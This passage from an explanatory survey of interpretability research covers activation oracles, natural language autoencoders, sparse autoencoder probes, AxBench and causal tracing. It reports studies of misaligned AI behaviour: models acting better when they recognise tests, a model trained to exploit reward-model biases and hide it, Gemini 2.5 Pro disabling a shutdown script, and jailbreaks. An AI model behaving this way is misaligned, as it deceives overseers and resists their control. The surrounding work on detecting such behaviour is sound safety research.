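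Both teams had nonetheless described individual neurons correctly, though neither had explained how the neurons work together. All the networks that Wu and colleagues examined had both the matrix pattern and the coset pattern, and an input function with both patterns must come from a set of points like the one above. The new account also explains why networks learn one set of $4\times4$ matrices much more often than another of the same size, as Chughtai and colleagues had found. The more common set needs at least 5 points and therefore 25 neurons, while the other needs at least 10 points and 100 neurons.

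Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' targeted changes on a network for which they knew the coset explanation couldn't hold, and the results went in the same direction. These interventions could have refuted the explanation, but passing them was only weak support for it. A tight bound from a short proof is strong support, but a bound of 0% doesn't refute an explanation, because the prover's estimates may have been too pessimistic. About half of the networks still have no verified explanation.

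### How far proofs have scaled

By 2026, researchers had non-trivial proofs of this kind for tiny networks that find a maximum, do modular addition (the clock example with a larger clock), or do group multiplication. Running every input through the group networks takes about two seconds and gives their accuracy, so the proof is useful as a test of the explanation. A short proof would be much more useful for a language model, because nobody could run every input through it.

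*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies writing proofs by hand as the main bottleneck and proposes deriving them from a crosscoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder but shares features between layers. In its experiments, the reconstruction got worse in deeper layers, which matters because a proof must allow for every reconstruction error. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) works on automating a related step, discovering circuits with provable guarantees. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) gives a theoretical analysis of how networks learn the group task during training, under simplified conditions in which the network sees every possible pair of inputs.

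Automation could reduce the labour, but small unexplained errors would still add up, as Gross and colleagues found. Suppose a network has 100 such errors of size 0.01. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.1. Without information about the signs, a proof has to allow for a total of 1. Errors that pass through several matrices can grow much faster. When Gross and colleagues simplified three of the matrices behind the attention table separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the bound became useless. They suspect that the errors in a real network often cancel for no reason that can be stated briefly, in which case no amount of understanding would give a short proof. They suggest giving up certainty and estimating how the errors typically behave.

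## Explanations of activations written by language models

A researcher can feed an activation from a large model into a second language model, called a verbalizer, which describes the activation in English. These explanations tend to be highly plausible because anyone can read them. It is much harder to establish whether they are true of the activation, and the best-known method for training verbalizers doesn't check this.

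### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a verbalizer that answers questions. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned copies of four language models for this. The oracle's prompt contains a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", and some placeholder tokens. After the oracle's second layer, the program takes an activation $v$ from the model under study, scales it to the length of the oracle's own activation $h$ at a placeholder, and adds the two:

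$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}.$$

The team trained the oracles on about a million examples with known answers. In some, the oracle had to answer questions about a system prompt or classify a text, and in others it had to predict the words before or after the activation.

The main tests involved secrets that didn't appear in the text. In one test, models had learned to hint at a word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that read the model's internals. So an oracle can sometimes extract something the prompt doesn't contain. This is harder to show on ordinary text, because the oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) says this problem makes oracles hard to evaluate.

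### Natural language autoencoders

Oracles need training examples with known answers, but nobody knows the right description of most activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* by scoring each description on whether a third model could rebuild the activation from it. They developed the method at Anthropic and applied it to several Claude models.

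A natural language autoencoder has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation $h$ in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a few short paragraphs, $z$. The reconstructor is a copy cut off at the layer that $h$ came from. It reads $z$ without seeing $h$, and a learned linear map plus a constant turns its activation on the last token into a guess, $\hat h$. Training tries to minimise the average squared error,

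$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat h\|^2 .$$

A sparse autoencoder has the same goal but passes the information through a list of numbers, where this method uses English.

Starting from exact copies of the model worked poorly, because the verbalizer had never seen an activation in place of a word and wrote nonsense. The team therefore began with a warm start, in which they cut off passages at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to describe what a language model "must be thinking about" there. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. Claude saw only the text, so the summaries are guesses about the model's processing. The team acknowledges that this introduces unknown biases.

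After the warm start, the two parts train together, the reconstructor by ordinary regression and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones with lower reconstruction error more likely. If three descriptions lead to errors of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, the third becomes more likely and the first less likely. A KL penalty keeps the text readable. It grows as the verbalizer's word choices move away from those it made after the warm start.

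The team reports progress as the fraction of variance explained,

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the autoencoder gets 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The warm start alone typically reached 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

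Fraser-Taliente and colleagues stress that this objective accepts any text the reconstructor can decode, even if the text is unreadable or its meaning has no connection with the activation. In early runs without the warm start, the text sometimes degenerated into gibberish while the FVE kept rising. A verbalizer could also do well by quoting the input. The team saw some quoting, although the descriptions are too short to hold the whole context. Because training does not ensure that the descriptions are true, the team tested them afterward in several ways.

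### From rabbit to mouse

Claude Opus 4.6 usually ends a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "rabbit". The verbalizer's description of the activation at the line break, before the second line begins, already mentioned a rabbit. To test whether the model had planned the rhyme, the team edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation at the line break. When they scaled this difference up enough, the "rabbit" endings disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common ones.

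The intended change occurred about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with one reconstructed from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on Claude Haiku 3.5, in a layer where earlier research had located the rhyme plan.

This shows that the reconstructor can turn an English edit into a change the model responds to. It is weaker evidence that the original description was right, because a push towards "mouse" might make a model write "mouse" even if it hadn't planned anything. A second experiment partly addresses this problem, because the edit didn't name the answer it produced. The team asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. When the team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the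 descriptions and applied the difference at a single token of the system prompt, odd numbers became more common. A random vector had less effect. However, the original behaviour depends on small details of the prompt, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

### Why Claude answered in Russian

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in another language to a prompt written entirely in English. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a prompt that mentioned vodka. The descriptions of its activations referred to Russian even before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the team replaced "vodka" with "champagne". Across five transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the language of the reply well before the switch and hardly mentioned any others.

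The team suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This is the most convincing of the case studies because the descriptions suggested a cause that researchers could look for elsewhere, and the evidence they found didn't depend on the autoencoder. That evidence confirms the suspicion about the data, but not every sentence the verbalizer wrote.

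### Invented details

Many of those sentences are false. For example, the verbalizer wrote that a passage about Korean history cited the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a historical source that the passage never mentioned. The team had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the checkable claims from descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations and compare them with the text. About 64% of claims about a passage's theme were true, but only 28% of claims about a named person or thing and 24% of claims about other details were. Most of the false claims were related to the passage's subject. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training.

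True claims were more likely than false ones to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. The team therefore looks for themes and repeated points in the descriptions, and gives little weight to any single detail. They also deleted claims one at a time and measured the reconstruction error. Deleting a true claim raised the error more on average than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text raised it more than deleting an unrelated one. These differences were too noisy for the team to use the reconstructor to tell whether an individual claim was true.

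All these checks test claims about the input, which anyone can read. People most want to trust claims about the model's own processing, but there is no text to compare those claims with. Nobody knows whether the verbalizer fabricates them as often as it fabricates claims about the input.

### Suspicions and hidden motives

One such claim is that a model suspects it is being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a post announcing the method, reports that the descriptions showed signs of this suspicion on 26% of problems from a coding benchmark and on less than 1% of ordinary conversations with Claude. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the figure was 16%, although Claude never said it suspected a test.

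Nobody can observe what the model believes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure changed as expected. It tended to fall when they rewrote the test prompts to look more realistic, and it rose or fell when they pushed the model's activations towards or away from a direction associated with being tested. Šekrst and Geld object that the measure would change in the same ways if the model's internal state registered only that prompts looked artificial. The percentages also depend on the counting method, because a transcript counts as suspicious if any of its 50 sampled descriptions does. If one description in a thousand were a false alarm, about 5% of transcripts would be flagged. The team recommends using the figures only for comparisons.

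To test whether the autoencoder helps uncover hidden motives, the researchers used a model whose motive was already known. Other researchers had trained this version of Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases of the reward models used to train chatbots. They had then taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so. An AI agent had to discover the motive behind the odd behaviour. Without access to the training data, agents succeeded 12 to 15% of the time with the autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools.

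The autoencoder had never trained on the documents about the Oxford study, but its verbalizer began as a copy of the model that had. Some of the knowledge in its descriptions could therefore have come from the verbalizer's weights. The result also depended on the layer, since descriptions from an autoencoder trained on a later layer mentioned particular biases but never the idea that connected them.

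### Whose knowledge is it?

The same ambiguity affects every verbalizer that is itself a language model. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) call information privileged if researchers can get it from a model's internals but not from its inputs and outputs. They tested two verbalizers that predate natural language autoencoders. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a model without training it further, while LIT, a forerunner of activation oracles, trains a model to answer questions about activations.

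Earlier studies had judged these methods on questions such as which currency a country uses, with the country named in the text that produced the activations. Li and colleagues gave the same language models the questions and that text, but no activations. With Llama, the model without activations got 64% right, as did LIT, while Patchscopes got 38%. With Ministral, the model without activations got 68%, LIT 61% and Patchscopes 27%. A benchmark that a model can pass without activations can't show that a verbalizer gets any information from them beyond what is in the input text.

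Li and colleagues then invented people and trained the target model on their biographies, so that the target knew facts the verbalizer did not. When each person's attributes fitted the stereotypes associated with their name, LIT named the right country 72% of the time. When the team shuffled the attributes among the people, its accuracy fell to 3%. When the names and attributes were fantasy, both methods scored 0% on everything. The team also gave the fantasy facts to the verbalizer alone. LIT then got 27% right on average, even though the target had never learned these facts. The verbalizers seemed to answer from their own knowledge.

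This is a serious concern about verbalizers, but it doesn't show that they can never convey privileged information. The activation oracles, which had more varied training, did recover secret words. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found something similar for the newer method. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's author. For almost all of the 32 phrasings of the questions, Qwen did better with descriptions of its own activations than with the text. Its activations apparently held information that it couldn't report when asked. But the larger Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so a capable reader might not have needed the activations.

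### What reconstruction rewards

If a good reconstruction required true descriptions, training should remove false ones. Researchers tested this in 2026 by tampering with the summaries used to warm-start an autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. In the first version, every summary ended with a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed. The verbalizer learned to repeat the sentence, and reinforcement learning removed it completely within 100 steps. In the second, Claude wrote a love of Carthage into the body of the summaries. After 200 steps, only 0.6% of descriptions still mentioned the city. Training removes material that takes up space and carries no information about the activation.

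It did not get rid of falsehoods. In a third version, Claude made its summaries as false as it could. After training, 0.7% of this verbalizer's claims were plausible, compared with 7.6% for an ordinary one, yet their FVEs were similar, at 0.68 and 0.70. One reason may be that the false summaries still usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly, and the reconstructor relies heavily on that part. False statements may also vary with the text in ways that the reconstructor can learn to decode. Even for the ordinary verbalizer, reinforcement learning lowered the share of plausible claims from 21% to 7.6%. The model was small, and its ordinary autoencoder was far less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6, so the exact percentages may not carry over.

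Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested single claims. The reconstruction score in this study is

$$\tilde r = \frac{\cos(\hat h, h) - c}{1 - c},$$

where $c$ is the average cosine similarity between reconstructions and the wrong activations. A score of 0 is chance level, and 1 is perfect. Dingeto changed one specific claim at a time to a false alternative and called the claim grounded if the score fell by more than a threshold. Suppose that $c$ is 0.5 and the cosine is 0.92, which gives a score of 0.84. If changing "1519" to "1619" lowers the cosine to 0.91, the score falls to 0.82, and with a threshold of 0.05 the date counts as ungrounded.

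A publicly released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.84 on ordinary web text, but only about 2% of the 1,517 claims were grounded. The score stayed high after paraphrasing but fell sharply when Dingeto masked the content words, so it depended on the general subject. The 2% is a lower bound, because in a control the grounding test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. The result is compatible with the earlier finding that deleting true claims does more damage than deleting false ones. Deleting a claim about a Korean king removes part of the theme, but replacing him with another Korean king does not.

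A verbalizer and a reconstructor can also develop a private code. In small artificial settings where Dingeto knew the true content of every activation, all five standard runs produced false wording that the reconstructor had learned to rely on. A separately trained reconstructor could make little use of this wording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such codes in the Claude autoencoders, because paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French hardly lowered the FVE.

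Denamganaï (2026) proved in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that reconstruction scores can't, in principle, detect this kind of problem. If someone swapped "rewarded" and "penalized" in every description and made the reconstructor swap them back before reconstructing the activations, the reconstructions and scores would stay the same, but a human reader would believe the opposite of the truth. The warm start and the KL penalty make such an exact reversal unlikely, but the score does not help prevent it.

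Denamganaï also measured how much a reader can learn in practice. For each of about 90 conversations per model, a language model wrote a true account and several fluent alternatives with one or two details changed. A judge then ranked the accounts using different kinds of evidence. A score of 0% means that the evidence helped no more than evidence from the wrong conversation, and 100% means a perfect ranking. The judge scored 92 to 100% with the transcript, but only 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma with the autoencoder's description. Answers from an activation oracle also fell short of the transcript. Readers of Qwen's descriptions did much better, scoring 58% or higher, when they only had to tell which conversation a description came from.

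Training can make the descriptions more accurate. Bazzani and Mossing added a reward for true claims at the end of training, which substantially reduced the false ones. Applying the reward throughout training made the text vague and full of hedges. Dingeto instead trained the model under study to keep chosen facts easy to read from its activations. In a small language model, this raised the share of true words in the descriptions from 6% to about 44%. This method works only for facts chosen in advance, and Dingeto points out that a fact can be stored in an activation without affecting what the model does.

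### Did the influence change the answer?

An auditor who sees a model agree with a user wants to know whether the user's opinion caused the agreement. The auditor can already see the opinion in the prompt and the agreement in the output, so only the link between them is new information. *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence* tested whether explanations from two released autoencoders include this kind of link. Each model answered survey questions twice, once normally and once with pressure towards one option, such as a statement that most people had chosen it. The model counted as swayed if its answer changed to that option.

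Researchers then used a simple classifier to predict three facts from the words of the descriptions. When the pressure came from a user's stated preference, the classifier predicted the model's answer with an AUROC of 0.99, the direction of the pressure with 0.81, and whether the pressure had changed the answer with only 0.60, where guessing gives 0.5. The next table compares this last score with the classifier's score from the model's answer alone and with the score of a linear probe on the same activations.

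| Kind of pressure | Description | Answer alone | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user states a preference | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| "Most people chose option (C)" | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.86 |

On these questions, the descriptions provided no information beyond what could be inferred from the answer. The probe did better, so the activations contained some relevant information. However, a probe can compute an answer that the network never computes, as the dog-head example showed. Denamganaï found the same pattern with hints planted in multiple-choice questions. A probe could detect whether the hint had caused the answer, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint.

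Sood suspected that training doesn't reward the verbalizer for mentioning the link. To test this, Sood added a sentence to each description saying that the opinion had swayed the model, or that it had not. The true sentence helped the reconstructor no more than the false one, which is consistent with the suspicion but doesn't confirm it. Both sentences made reconstruction worse than an unrelated sentence did, perhaps because they were unlike anything in the reconstructor's training data. The test also used a different set of questions, for which the descriptions had predicted swayed answers fairly well, with scores of 0.83 or more. Those questions covered only 32 distinct claims, which probably made the prediction easier.

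Sood originally planned to have a language model judge the descriptions, as many studies do. To test the judge, Sood planted a unique word in every description from a swayed run and asked the judge to pick the swayed run from each pair. Picking by that word would have given a score of 100%, but the judge was right 43% of the time for one autoencoder and 70.5% for the other. When a judge finds nothing in a description, it may therefore have missed something that is there.

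Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied causes that nobody had planted. In one case, Gemma misread a short function called randomNum(max, min), and the error nearly vanished when they renamed the two parameters a and b. They collected many such edits, only some of which changed the model's behaviour, and asked an AI agent to predict which ones did. Giving the agent an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder made it no more accurate than it was with the transcript alone. The natural language autoencoder's text usually mentioned both the edited feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but it included a claim that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

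Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. That could explain the results on natural behaviour, but it fits less well with the probes that detected the effect of hints and social pressure. They also found that long training can make descriptions less useful. Mentions of the method behind a mathematical answer became more common early in training and then less common, even as reconstruction kept improving.

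### Identifying an activation and explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that these failures follow from what reconstruction requires. Their example is a description saying that a state fires on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first half identifies the state by indicating where it lies in the space of activations. The second half characterizes it by saying what it does. If the first half is enough to rebuild the activation, deleting the second does not lower the score. Replacing the second half with a false account, for instance that the model is estimating the reader's social class, lowers the score only to the extent that the new words shift the reconstructed vector. The score therefore depends on how close the reconstructed vector is to the activation, and it can be just as close with a false account as with a true one.

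The "mouse" and "penalty" edits changed the meaning of the text, which changed the reconstruction and then the model's behaviour, so they look like counterexamples. Šekrst and Geld reply that the new words picked out a different region of the space, and that the evidence about what the state does came from the model's response. A misleading phrase that produced the same reconstruction would have received the same reconstruction score. Their reply seems right, and it implies that those experiments are valuable because of the intervention.

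Fraser-Taliente and colleagues largely agree about what the score can show. They use the descriptions to generate hypotheses, which they then confirm by other means, such as steering, attribution graphs or a search of the training data. On this view, the Russian case went as it should, and a tool that is often wrong can still be useful if it suggests causes that researchers would not have thought to look for.

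Šekrst and Geld answer that researchers can confirm the tool's descriptions of ordinary behaviour, but not in the cases where the tool matters most. If a model in use were concealing a goal or suspected it was being tested, researchers would have no record of the truth to compare with the description. This slightly overstates the problem, because a claim about a hidden goal implies that the model will behave in particular ways on new prompts, and an auditor can try them. But a successful prediction would not settle whether "goal" or "suspicion" was the right word for the state behind the behaviour, and many of the headlines about the method depend on those words.

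They propose that researchers report the two kinds of statement separately, publish the rate of false claims alongside the FVE, and treat a claim about what a state does as unconfirmed until an intervention has tested it. They would test a claim as in the rhyme experiment, by editing it, reconstructing both versions, and pushing the model along the difference. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the score doesn't support the claim. If it does change, the model's behaviour can count for or against the claim. The test would be easy to automate but often inconclusive, since the intervention replaced even the well-supported rabbit plan with a mouse only about half the time.

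## Practical usefulness as a check

An unreliable tool can still be useful, as the case of Claude's Russian replies showed, and some researchers judge explanations mainly by whether they help with a task. They choose a task whose result anyone can measure, such as detecting harmful requests, and check whether the explanation helps more than simpler methods do. This approach competes with the idea that claims should reduce to circuits, because it doesn't require researchers to trace anything back to the weights.

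### Google DeepMind's change of approach

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, explains why the company's interpretability team stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now starts from a goal that matters for the safety of future AI systems, which it calls a North Star. It then looks for a proxy task that can be measured on today's models and should track progress towards that goal. For example, if the goal is to find hidden aims in future systems, a proxy task is to discover an aim that other researchers trained into a model, as in the test with chocolate in recipes.

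The team gives several reasons for thinking that near-complete reverse engineering is still far out of reach:

- Superposition may spread features over several layers, not just several neurons.
- Models now often reach an answer by sampling long texts, over many turns and with calls to outside tools, so there is much more to explain than one pass through the network.
- Sparse autoencoders leave a significant error that shows no sign of going away. Larger ones find new concepts in what smaller ones left out, which suggests that the error is more than interference.
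- Later layers compensate for ablations, which muddies causal experiments.
- Networks designed to be readable show no sign of becoming cheap enough to compete with the most capable models.

These are good reasons to doubt that anyone will soon fully explain a large model. They are weaker reasons to reject circuits as a foundation, because a researcher can check one claim against the weights without explaining everything else. The team doesn't want ambitious work to stop, but wants to judge it by its results on tasks rather than by its approximation error.

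Its main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before the model's release in 2025. The usual tests for misaligned behaviour found a rate of 0%, but the model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. When researchers subtracted a steering vector, a direction in the activations that they had linked to being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. They had built the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Their understanding of what was going on inside the model was still very incomplete.

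The 8% figure was useful to Anthropic, but it is weaker evidence about the mechanism. Google DeepMind says the vector may also have contained concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could have caused the behaviour it seemed to reveal. The team doubts this happened. It also reports that several other vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it blackmail anyone, so the result depends on which vector the researchers choose.

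Sometimes researchers can find a useful explanation without access to the network's internals. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was told to solve some maths problems, learned that it would be shut down before finishing, and sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and guessed that it was confused about which instruction came first. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied.

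### Detecting harmful requests

The team changed its mind in large part because of its work on sparse autoencoders. It had spent much of 2024 on them, measuring progress by how well they reconstructed activations at a given sparsity, and felt it had learned little about whether they were useful. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind therefore tested them on a practical task and published the results in 2025.

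The task was to tell from a model's activations whether a user's request was harmful. A linear probe can learn accidental patterns in its training data. If the entries of an autoencoder correspond to real concepts, a probe that uses only a few of them should have less opportunity to learn such patterns and should work better on unfamiliar requests. The team trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 from other sources, with different jailbreaks (wordings meant to get around a model's safety training). Some requests looked harmful but asked for something innocent, such as synonyms for the words in a dangerous question.

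The ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar requests. A single autoencoder entry couldn't fit the training data. About 20 entries together could, and they also did well on fresh requests of the same kind, but they were clearly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar ones. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

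The autoencoders did help reveal a flaw in the data. One of the best entries for separating the two groups seemed to respond to question marks, and the team realised that only the harmless examples contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too.

Smith and colleagues found it surprisingly hard to interpret the failure. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder could do worse than a linear probe. The autoencoder may also have missed some of the relevant directions, or it may represent accidental patterns just as well as meaningful ones. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions lost 0.04 to 0.05 AUROC on the unfamiliar requests, which is some evidence that information was missing. The experiment shows that these autoencoders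 were a poor choice for this task, but it can't show whether their entries were false descriptions of the model.

### A hundred more tasks

One task could have been a bad match for autoencoders. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used 113 classification datasets to test whether autoencoders help someone who already has ordinary probes. For each dataset, they picked the best ordinary method on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data. They then repeated the process with autoencoder probes added to the options, and they call this the "quiver of arrows" test. Choosing on validation data matters because anyone who tries enough autoencoders and keeps the best test score will find one that appears to win.

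Adding autoencoders did not improve results on average, whether training data were plentiful, scarce or unbalanced. They also didn't help in direct comparisons where the training data were mislabelled, and they often did worse when the test inputs differed from the training inputs.

The results depended heavily on the baseline. Probes on autoencoder entries at the last token of a text beat ordinary probes on 2.2% of datasets. On a subset of 60 datasets, the figure rose to 19.6% when the autoencoder probes could use the whole text and the ordinary probes still used only the last token. When the ordinary probes could also use the whole text, the figure fell to 8.7%, so more than half of the apparent wins came from an unequal comparison. Kantamneni and colleagues suspect that a weak baseline may also explain an earlier report that autoencoder probes were slightly better.

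These experiments also exposed a misleading label. A language model had described one entry as "mentions of living rooms", and the entry detected the phrase "living room" in English text with an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations, its AUROC fell to 0.64, and it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. Testing on more English text would have supported the label, but the error showed up because the practical task included a second language.

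### Detecting a concept and producing it

A direction that detects a concept may not change what the model writes. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested methods for both detection and steering in two Gemma 2 models, using 500 concepts for each of four layers, taken from existing labels of autoencoder entries. For detection, a method had to distinguish texts that contain a concept from texts that don't. For steering, it had to make the model include the concept in its answers to unrelated instructions.

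Another language model scored each steered answer from 0 to 2 on the concept, the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so scores of 2, 2 and 1 give

$$\frac{3}{\tfrac12+\tfrac12+1} = 1.5,$$

and a zero on any of them gives zero overall. An answer that mentions baseball in every sentence but ignores the question therefore gets nothing.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
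|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Autoencoder entry that carries the label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder entry chosen with training data | 0.917 | 0.157 |
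| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |

The linear probe was among the best detectors and among the worst methods for steering, which fits the earlier doubts about probes. The autoencoder was poor at both when Wu and colleagues used the entry already labelled with the concept. When they used training data to choose an entry instead, steering didn't improve, but detection rose to 0.917, so the dictionary usually contained a much better detector under a different label. They accept that the poor results partly reflect shallow automatic labels.

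The last row shows a limitation of the benchmark. A classifier that counts words, with no access to the network, scored 0.914, so a method could match that score without having found anything about how Gemma works. The word-count classifier is a baseline similar to a computational null. Without it, 0.917 would look like strong evidence that the autoencoder had found the model's own concept.

Better labels have since improved the steering results. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched autoencoder entries to the tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They discarded rare tags, as well as entries with little effect on the output, and kept the 50 best matches for each site. On several sites, these entries steered the larger Gemma model about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but not as well as prompting.

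This shows that many entries affect the output in the way a good label would predict, so the earlier failure was partly due to poor labels. But Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches, and the entries they selected steered better than random ones even with their old labels. They also took the LoRA score from AxBench, which used different concepts. Prompting did better on the new concepts than on the old ones, and LoRA might have too.

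### Where a fact is stored and where to change it

Until 2023, many researchers assumed that the place where a model stores a fact is also the place to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.

They located each fact by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", GPT-J predicts "Seattle" with a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the words "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original activations in a few neighbouring layers and computes

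$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{noised}}} .$$

If restoring some layers brought the probability back to 0.462, the effect would be 0.5. A large effect suggests that those layers carry the fact.

To change a fact, they used ROME, which slightly changes the weights of one MLP so that the model gives a chosen false answer. If the location matters, ROME should work best where tracing finds the fact. But the correlation between the tracing effect and ROME's success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's usual choice for this model, and close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in ROME's success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

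Those percentages should be read with care because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Most of the variance probably comes from the difference between the last layer and the rest, which left very little for tracing to explain. However, Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods and measures of success. They also tried a task closer to tracing, in which the edit had to make the model give the true answer despite the noise. In that task, the tracing effect was related to success, but the choice of layer still predicted it far better.

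The residual stream helps explain this. Suppose layer 18 adds 3 to the logit for "Seattle". An edit at layer 6 that leads the model to add 5 to the logit for "Paris" changes the answer without changing layer 18's contribution. Layer 18 still supplies "Seattle", but an engineer can't use that fact to predict where an edit will work. For the same reason, a successful edit at layer 6 doesn't show that the fact was stored there. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) reports that the best edit to 16 attention heads made a model about as truthful as fine-tuning the whole model did, but concludes that this success is no evidence that truthfulness was located in those heads.

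Later studies have had mixed results. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared tracing and editing in two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The correlation between the two across layers was 0.98 in one model and 0.33 in the other. In *Where Identity Lives* (2026), layers chosen by tracing and two other tests mattered for making a model forget particular people without damaging its other knowledge.

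Tracing may also be bad at locating facts. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) used it to locate the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and got layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on how the prompt was worded. If tracing is inaccurate, some of the mismatch that Hase and colleagues found could come from a bad description of the network. The layer 18 example shows why a mismatch is possible even when the description is perfect.

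### What a useful result is evidence of

Testing explanations on practical tasks is a good way to find the ones that aren't useful. Reconstruction scores and plausible labels had encouraged years of research on sparse autoencoders, but a comparison with a linear probe showed that this research had helped little with this kind of detection. Success on a task, though, is evidence for an explanation only if a false explanation would probably have failed. Jacovi and Goldberg's highlighted words helped people spot wrong answers without describing how the system reached them. A true explanation can also be useless for a particular task, as a perfect account of curve detectors would be for filtering harmful requests.

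Google DeepMind's broad use of "proxy task" narrows this gap, because the task can be to test a prediction that follows from the explanation. For example, if a single direction controls whether a model refuses requests, removing that direction should make the model comply with harmful requests. Such a test provides the same kind of evidence as the intervention experiments and has the same weakness.

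The team also warns that people can optimise for the proxy and forget the goal. A lie detector that responds only when a model writes "I should lie now" could score very well on a benchmark and miss every lie that matters. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, yogesh takes this as a reason to choose between understanding the model and improving the metric. That seems too strict, because researchers can look for cases where doing well on the proxy would not achieve the goal, and DeepMind recommends doing so regularly. But finding those cases may require some of the understanding that the proxy was supposed to replace.

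### The dispute over the field's record

Hendrycks and Hiscott go further than DeepMind in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), arguing that researchers should assume mechanistic interpretability won't work and put fewer resources into it. They think large networks are complex systems like the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while a person can work with perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, they argue, engineers could probably have built a much smaller model. A short explanation will therefore leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

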